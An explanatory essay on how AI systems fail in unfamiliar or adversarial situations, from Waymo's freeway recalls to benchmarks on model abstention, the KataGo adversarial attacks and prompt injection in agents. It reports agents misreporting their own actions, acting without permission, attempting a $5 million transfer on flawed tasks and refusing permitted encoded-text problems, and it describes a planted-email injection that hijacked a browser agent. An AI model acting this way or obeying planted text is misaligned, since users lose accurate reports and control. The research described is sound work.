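Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo reported these events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

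Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owns all the cars, so in such a recall it files a public description of the defect and then changes the software or limits where the cars may go, without sending them to a garage.

The company said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both. A better detector of unfamiliar scenes would help with the first problem, but it might not help a car that recognized the cones and gave them too little weight.

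An amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July, describes the repair. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though the press did not report this until July, as in Holt (2026), *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

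The repair didn't solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

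The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the repairs that followed the May incidents.

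Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a repair, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways.

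In calculating the effect of the heavy tail of rare situations, Koopman assumed that a kind of surprise disappears once engineers have fixed it. In the freeway case, much the same surprise came back after a fix. All 24 incidents could be counted as one kind that Waymo has failed to fix, which is a problem even if the number of kinds is small. That reading is at least as natural as calling a missed ramp sign and a gap between cones different kinds, which would make the freeway case a small example of the tail.

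It is hard to tell whether the June repair lowered the rate of incidents without knowing how many freeway miles Waymo's cars drove before and after it. Waymo listed 13 incidents from about the first six months of freeway service and 11 from the four and a half months after service resumed. But its June report also mentions unspecified "other events", and the company later added freeway rides in Austin.

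At least 15 of the 24 incidents happened on just three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. One would expect such clustering from cars that share the same software.

### School buses, floods and police officers

Waymo's cars have had trouble with several other situations that most drivers understand.

In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had instructions not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 traffic citations and no collisions. School buses were already familiar to the cars, but the update broke something that had worked before, which is why Koopman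 warns that past safety data lose value when the software changes.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

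Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, had meanwhile asked Waymo to take a much simpler step and keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it would do so (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo evidently didn't do this in full, because one of its cars passed an Austin school bus at 7:55 on a weekday morning the following January.

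On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo responded the same day by excluding roads and weather with a high risk of floods. The company still had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

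On 8 May, a police officer was directing traffic by hand and signalled a Waymo to stop, which it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and crashed, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

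The cases differ in where the process broke down:

| Situation | What the car got right | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Sometimes it may have recognized the closure | It missed the closure or gave other hazards priority |
| School bus, autumn 2025 | It slowed or stopped | It moved off to get out of the bus's way |
| Flooded road | It detected the water and slowed | It didn't stop |
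| Police hand signals | It obeyed the officer | It moved once it could no longer see the officer |

In the last three cases, the car had already responded to the thing that mattered. These cars often noticed it and then did the wrong thing, so perfect detection of unfamiliar cases would have prevented fewer of the failures than one might expect. People who reply that a system can stop or ask when it notices an unfamiliar case tend to treat noticing as the hard part.

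Driverless cars have also blocked streets during city-wide disruptions. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled in the streets. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 by hand, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked junctions in the same city as a crowd of more than 100,000 left a fireworks show. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those cars caught fire.

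Companies often call such situations edge cases. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* quotes a federal regulator who rejected the label in a July letter: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The regulator and the companies could both be right in a sense, because emergencies that happen every day in a large city can still be rare in a car's training data.

The regulator's point matters more for judging the developers. In Chollet's terms, a flooded road or a police officer at a junction may be new to the system but not to its engineers, who could have prepared for it. These failures are therefore weak evidence about situations that nobody could foresee, but better evidence that a machine may still fail in a situation its engineers foresaw, even after they tried to fix the problem.

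In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan compares the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol with how he reacted when he first saw the same manoeuvre, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. He had never heard of it and found it confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind. His story is only an anecdote, but it illustrates well what Marcus and Cummings think machine learning lacks. Hogan is more optimistic than they are, and expects Waymo to learn such things gradually, through successive recalls.

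### What remote assistants do

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, the car can send a question to a person in a remote office. The person gives information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself. When it works well, this is the arrangement that supporters of abstention recommend.

The Austin incident in January 2026 shows how remote assistance can go wrong. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a query to an assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

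The car correctly stopped and requested help, but it would have been safer without the answer. Waiting would have delayed it by perhaps a minute, while a wrong answer could have led to a child's death. Given that risk, Waymo could have required a second person to agree before the car moved, or made it wait until the lights stopped flashing regardless of what anyone said.

People at the scene did no better, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Those drivers had less excuse than the assistant because the bus was in front of them. This supports the argument that critics should judge AI against what people actually do, but it is also a reason not to rely on people as the last safeguard.

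Remote help is harder to use at speed, as Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). A car at 70 mph covers about 630 metres in the 20 seconds an assistant might need to understand the scene, and that may be the whole length of a construction zone. In June, Waymo gave its assistants more ways to help, but these are no use when the car doesn't detect that it needs help.

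Stopping to wait is not always safe either. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. A little over two minutes after it stopped, a fifth vehicle swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

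A few months later, a passenger in Miami said a Waymo had reached the edge of its permitted area, stopped across a freeway ramp, and stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck moved it. In both cases the car stayed within its permitted area but created a new danger by doing so. Understanding AI found that Waymo's own mistakes in its 78 crashes were nearly always cautious ones like these.

### How both records can be true

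A driverless car can be much safer than human drivers on average and much worse in particular situations, because nearly all of its miles are ordinary. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. Suppose a driverless car has 1.2 per million on ordinary roads, but one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed lane or an emergency scene, where the car is 20 times as likely as a person to crash. Its overall rate rises only to about 1.21, which is 70% lower than the human rate. Even if the car were 1,000 times as likely as a person to crash in those places, its overall rate would be 60% lower than the human rate.

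The IIHS data also end in 2024, almost a year before Waymo offered driverless freeway rides to the public. They are good evidence about the streets where the cars drove then, but very weak evidence about freeways. A company that cites its overall record to defend a new kind of driving is applying a test result outside the conditions of the test.

The two records also count different events. The IIHS study counts crashes, but Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 freeway incidents of October and November. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the company's statistics. The lack of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but 11 incidents are too few to show that such driving is safe. If the incidents were independent, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as 24%.

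They were also rare relative to the whole service. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave about 2.6 million rides between 1 October and 6 November, so the eight incidents in closed lanes come to about one for every 330,000 rides. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, because many of those rides never went near a freeway. A passenger would have little reason to worry, but a road worker behind the cones might, because any car in a fleet of thousands could drive through them.

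As a fleet of driverless cars grows, its total number of crashes can rise even while its crash rate falls. Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it had many more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

The DMV's ban was reasonable, although it might cause more injuries than it prevents if some passengers switch to human drivers, who crash more often on average. Waymo hasn't shown that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, because its best evidence comes from other roads. The ban mainly makes rides longer or more expensive, and the people most at risk, road workers and police officers, gain nothing from a passenger's faster trip. The decision resembles Koopman's proposal for separate minimum standards that a good average can't override.

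### What carries over to other work

Driving is a poor guide to how often AI will fail elsewhere. A car's software has learned one job from driving data, while a language agent has learned from text on almost every subject and may find fewer situations completely new. But the rules of the road change slowly and every trip has a clear destination, whereas a firm may ask its agent to do something nobody there has done before.

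Driving also differs from most office work in that a crash can kill someone within a second, while office work can usually wait. An AI agent that processes invoices can therefore be less reliable than a driverless car and still be worth using. Surgery and running a power grid are more like driving, because stopping halfway can be as dangerous as carrying on.

Few other AI systems can be measured as well as driverless cars. They have driven well over 100 million miles, their sensors record what happened, and collisions are easy to see. Police records also provide a human standard to compare them with. A firm may have no such standard for its AI agent, because it may never have counted how often its staff make mistakes. Even in driving, the evidence depends on what companies choose to publish. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in its data don't disclose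 their driverless miles. Similarly, if a supplier of AI agents reports how many failures its customers have had but not how many tasks the agents attempted, nobody can tell how reliable the agents are.

Other AI systems can probably also be restricted faster than they can be repaired. Waymo excluded roads at risk of flooding the same day a car drove into water, and took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them entered closed lanes. Its repairs took months, and some didn't work. Waymo could act quickly because it controls every car and could remove one kind of driving while the rest of the service continued. A firm that wants to let an agent work alone should build it so that someone can withdraw one task, such as paying invoices from new suppliers, without shutting down everything else.

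The freeway case is also a reason to count near misses. California's regulators acted because cars kept entering places where people were working, although none had hit a worker. A firm could do the same by recording every payment its agent attempted that a spending limit or a clerk blocked. If the agent tried to pay the same kind of duplicate bill 11 times, the firm would know it had a problem even though it hadn't lost any money.

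## Whether current AI systems know when they are out of their depth

A record of blocked payments shows a firm what its agent got wrong, but only after the agent has tried to pay. To stop or ask in time, the agent has to recognize a doubtful case before it acts. Researchers have found this hard to achieve even in much simpler systems. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for estimating how likely a classifier's answers are to be right. Estimates that were good on familiar data got worse as the images and text grew less like the training data, which is when people need them most. *Trust Issues* (2020) likewise concluded that such estimates don't reliably detect cases unlike the training data in medical tables.

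Those systems could only choose from a list of labels. A language model can write "I don't know" or ask a question, which should make abstaining easier, but it still needs a way to tell when to do so.

### How to measure a model's confidence

The easiest way to try to find out whether a model is out of its depth is to ask it how likely it is to be right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which stated confidence became better calibrated as models grew, given the right prompt, and several in which stated confidence performed poorly or didn't generalize well. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration can improve while their discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, lags behind. A model also learns from its training how confident to sound, so "90% sure" may be accurate for ordinary invoices but unreliable for a new kind.

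Another way is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so the disagreement showed that it was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, and the right answer is 1. If a model gives only two answers, any two attempts will agree at least half the time, so this check would often have passed a wrong answer. It would also miss an error that an agent makes every time, such as mistaking credit notes for bills.

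Researchers can also look for signs of doubt in a network's internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry an internal signal that a problem has no solution, yet often answer it anyway. This is promising because developers may be able to use that signal. However, a program that reads the signal usually has to be trained on examples, so it may misread the signal in unfamiliar cases.

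Finally, a second model can check the first. Kirichenko and colleagues used one model to judge whether others had abstained. When they showed the judge the other models' written reasoning as well as their final answers, it found more expressions of doubt but also raised more false alarms, especially with a model trained to keep questioning its own work. A second model may also share the first one's blind spots.

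### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development.

Models first learn to predict text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with only this training will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The proof builds on the Good-Turing estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because they all appear repeatedly in the training data.

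Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know. But most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

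Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models how much an error costs. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, a model should answer only when

chance of being right > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. By the formula, they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. Chow's rule would require the invoice agent to be 99.8% sure before risking $10,000.

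Checking whether two answers agreed reduced errors in all four models. It also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to use it. Once the instructions stated the penalty for errors, the same check improved every model's score.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is right when the model has some sign of doubt and guesses anyway. Scoring that doesn't reward guessing will help less when the model is confident and wrong, which is the more worrying possibility in unfamiliar cases.

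### Questions that models should not answer

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, drawn from 20 datasets. In an example Kirichenko and colleagues give, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, ask for opinions or concern events after the model's training.

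The 20 models abstained on almost all of one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but on almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical set. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in maths and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

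These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two pairs are a small sample for judging reasoning training in general. A newer test, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. It then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. When the right answer was present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra on 63%.

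Removing the right answer raised these abstention rates by only five percentage points on average. Astra had the largest increase, from 63.0% to 74.1%, and only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had statistically significant increases. If 100 of 10,000 such questions had no right answer, Astra would abstain on about 74 of those and about 6,237 of the others. Only 1.2% of its abstentions would then be on questions with no right answer, compared with 1% if it abstained at random. The other abstentions wouldn't necessarily be mistakes, since Astra might not know the answers. But a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model can tell a sound question from a faulty one.

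Models can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Relay-Bench* (2026) gave three models long reasoning problems and offered no reward for abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest usable answers, and only one of them was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had much higher shares of wrong answers. The paper suggests that Opus 4.7 tends more strongly to avoid hallucinating. However, Opus 4.7 also refused every problem in one group that involved encoded text, apparently because of safeguards against misuse.

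### Tests of unfamiliarity itself

Most of these tests measure whether a model notices that a question is faulty or too hard. Such a question can still be about something familiar, like a question about a dog's medicine that leaves out the dog's weight. *PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliarity by asking about terms and entities that don't exist, which no model can have learned about in training.

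The main group of models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what such a term meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The terms were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so models were about twice as likely to miss the problem when the question implied that the term was real. People who delegate work usually make similar assumptions, as when a firm asks its agent to pay a bill without asking whether the supplier exists. The firm might catch more unfamiliar bills by making the agent answer that question first.

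The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the good scores may reflect general caution. Most of the models were small and are now old.

AbstentionBench includes another kind of unfamiliar case, questions whose answers changed after a model's training ended. More accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining on these, perhaps because they have a confident but outdated answer to more of them.

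### When agents should stop

A wrong answer can be corrected, but an agent that wrongly cancels a flight may be unable to get the seat back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two records. The agent could pass the flawed task by refusing or asking for clarification.

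On average, the agents passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at stopping when a task was flawed, at 79.0%, but it passed only 76.5% of the sound tasks. No agent passed both tasks in more than 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acted or always refused would not pass both tasks in any pair.

Agents stopped much more often for some reasons than for others. The table shows each company's best model and includes only pairs in which the model passed the sound task.

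| Reason to stop | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |
| A critical tool fails | 96.2% | 60.3% | 92.9% |
| A risk emerges during the task | 88.1% | 89.3% | 71.4% |
| The action has high stakes | 77.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% |
| The instructions conflict | 75.7% | 65.0% | 43.3% |
| A necessary detail is missing | 73.0% | 76.1% | 71.2% |
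| The request is ambiguous | 57.7% | 34.5% | 37.1% |
| The evidence conflicts | 52.5% | 40.0% | 34.1% |

Each row is based on fewer than 40 pairs, so the figures are rough. But the pattern makes sense, since a missing tool gets in the agent's way, while an agent can carry on despite conflicting evidence. Unfamiliar cases are often more like the bottom rows, because nothing stops an agent from paying a strange invoice as if it were an ordinary one.

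Like Waymo's cars, the agents often noticed a reason to stop but continued anyway. When the reason emerged during a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received the relevant information from a tool. Agents also stopped about as often on tasks that only required a report as on tasks that would change something, although under Chow's rule they should have been more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

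### When agents should ask permission

Sometimes an agent understands a task but doesn't know whether the user would approve of a particular step. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the Trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

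Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the models agreed with the students' majority label 51% to 73% of the time. Each student matched the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios, so the best model was close to the human level by this measure.

Pochampally then showed that a system can often agree with the students while ignoring differences that matter. A simple rule that looked for risky words and a few phrases about missing information matched the students 69% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so its score can't be fairly compared with the models' scores.

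Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often a model chose to act, by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 53 for GPT-OSS-20B. A firm that tested its agent with only one wording could therefore get a misleading result.

The most important result is that every model asked the user less often when it had tools and did the tasks itself than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including whether anyone mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. The drop is still a strong reason to test agents by having them do tasks instead of asking them what they would do.

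### What users notice

If an agent doesn't stop when it is out of its depth, its user may still catch the mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways users didn't expect. In 4.2% of the reports, the agent took consequential steps without asking, and in 1.2% it asked needlessly. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so these figures don't show that the first problem is three times as common.

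The category closest to failure in unfamiliar situations, agents sticking to a plan after circumstances had changed, made up only 0.5% of the reports. Such failures may be rare, or users may describe them in other ways, such as ignoring instructions, which made up 13% of reports.

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of each kind of failure. Users generally expected the kinds they considered more serious, such as bypassing security controls or acting without permission, to be harder to notice. These ratings may exaggerate the danger, since people who had experienced a failure tended to consider it less serious. But in 10% of the Reddit reports, agents misreported their own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file they hadn't touched. A clerk who relies on the agent's account of its work could miss those failures.

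### What a firm can expect

*AgentAbstain*, the best guide to how often agents stop when they should, suggests a rate of about 60% for a typical agent and 80% for the best one tested. In the invoice example, the expected harm would be $1.64 per invoice at the typical rate and 84 cents at the best one, compared with $2 if half the unfamiliar invoices go unnoticed. Neither rate is close to the 95% needed to reduce the harm to 20 cents.

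The rate for unfamiliar invoices may well be lower, because *AgentAbstain* gave the agent a definite reason to stop in every flawed task, and a new kind of invoice might not contain one. But the test didn't include the newest models, and the right instructions might help agents as they helped the models in *AbstentionBench*.

AI models have improved less consistently at stopping when they should than at doing the work. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude models stopped when they should 13 percentage points more often than older ones, and newer Gemini models 22 points more often. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at sound tasks but worse at stopping. An agent that passed the sound task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the flawed one, where it should stop. Better models therefore won't necessarily know their limits better, but the gains by Claude and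 Gemini are evidence that this ability can improve. If Kalai and colleagues are right, progress has been uneven partly because most tests reward answering but not abstaining.

If a firm can describe a kind of unfamiliar invoice, it can write a rule for it instead of relying on the agent's judgement. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules that settled whether to act or ask, they were right 97% to 100% of the time, and their few errors were all unnecessary questions. With a rule such as "ask about any supplier we have paid fewer than three times", the agent can look up the payment history instead of judging whether the invoice is unfamiliar. The agent would still need its own judgement for invoices that the rules don't cover, such as a regular supplier's bill for something the firm never ordered.

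## What changes when an adversary chooses the unfamiliar case

A regular supplier's bill for something the firm never ordered may be an honest mistake, or it may come from a thief who has taken over the supplier's email account. A failure rate measured on ordinary invoices applies only if invoices arrive more or less at random, but a thief chooses which invoice to send and can try another if the first one doesn't work.

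Suppose the agent wrongly pays one random invoice in 1,000. An honest supplier who sends ten invoices has about a 1% chance of being wrongly paid at least once. An attacker who makes *n* independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of succeeding at least once, which is 50% after 693 attempts and more than 99.99% after 10,000. If each attempt costs a cent, 10,000 attempts cost $100.

If the failure rate were one in a million, 10,000 blind attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time, so greater reliability does protect against guessing. But a thief who learns from each attempt needs fewer of them, and can reuse whatever works. The two kinds of failure rate therefore measure different things:

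average failure rate = Σ P(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

adversary's success rate = the largest *f*(*x*) the adversary can find

Here P(*x*) is how often case *x* comes up in ordinary work, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails on it. If the agent always wrongly pays one strange kind of invoice that makes up a millionth of its work, those mistakes add almost nothing to its average failure rate, but a thief who discovers that kind of invoice succeeds every time. For the same reason, a firm that sees the agent handle 3,000 test invoices without a mistake learns little about how it would do against an opponent.

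### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The cleanest test of this comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture the other side's by surrounding them. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any person. Go seems to favour the defender, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass. KataGo had also learned by playing against itself, so it had always faced an opponent trying to win.

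Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run the copy's neural network on any position and see the output, but not the network's inner workings. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the ring. Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

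| Search by KataGo before each move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 steps | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million steps | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million steps | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching longer helped it against the adversary, but not nearly enough, even at 10 million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

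The attacker plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it lost, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A rule requiring KataGo to ask for help when in doubt would have been useless until then.

A person can use the same weakness. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Kellin Pelrine as an amateur, though he was the research team's Go expert. After studying the attacker's games, he won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

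People, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary play were therefore a misleading guide to how it would do against someone looking for a flaw. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* concludes more generally that a system can usually be better than top professionals but worse than an amateur in particular situations. It is less certain how widely this applies, since Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

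### Repairs that worked until someone attacked again

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions like those in the attack. By May 2023, a new version using very little search had beaten the original attacker in all 50 games. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against a version using 4,096 steps of search.

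In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, to test whether the old design caused the weakness. The last column gives results with 65,536 steps of search.

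| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the known attack | Never lost to the original | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 42% |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% to the original, with much less search | Lost 78% |

All three new attackers still captured rings of stones, but the rings varied in size or in what lay inside them. People could defend against all of these variations about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned to avoid particular rings without learning the general danger, much as Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a repair. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. An attack that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at a lower level of search.

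The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the arms-race version in 81% of games when that version used 512 steps of search, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that more search cut another attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. The obstacle is finding those attacks. In their arms race, this took 18 times as much computing power as repairing the weaknesses.

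Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later mixed the two types of network. Their estimate of the original attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. This is a real improvement in recognizing rings, but the estimate comes from 24 recorded games by an old attacker, and all three of Tseng's defences also did well against old attackers.

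The same cycle has run for years in other areas of machine learning. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such defences, describes how each defence tends to address a specific attack, and researchers then find another attack that gets past it. The defender has to block every possible attack because a single successful one is enough for the attacker.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

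Language agents face a version of this problem called prompt injection. Even without access to the agent, an attacker can put instructions into something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration attack on the agent built into Atlas, the company's web browser. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read a planted email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI had trained another AI system to find such attacks, and it found some that the company's human testers had missed.

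In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to give more weight to the user's words, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

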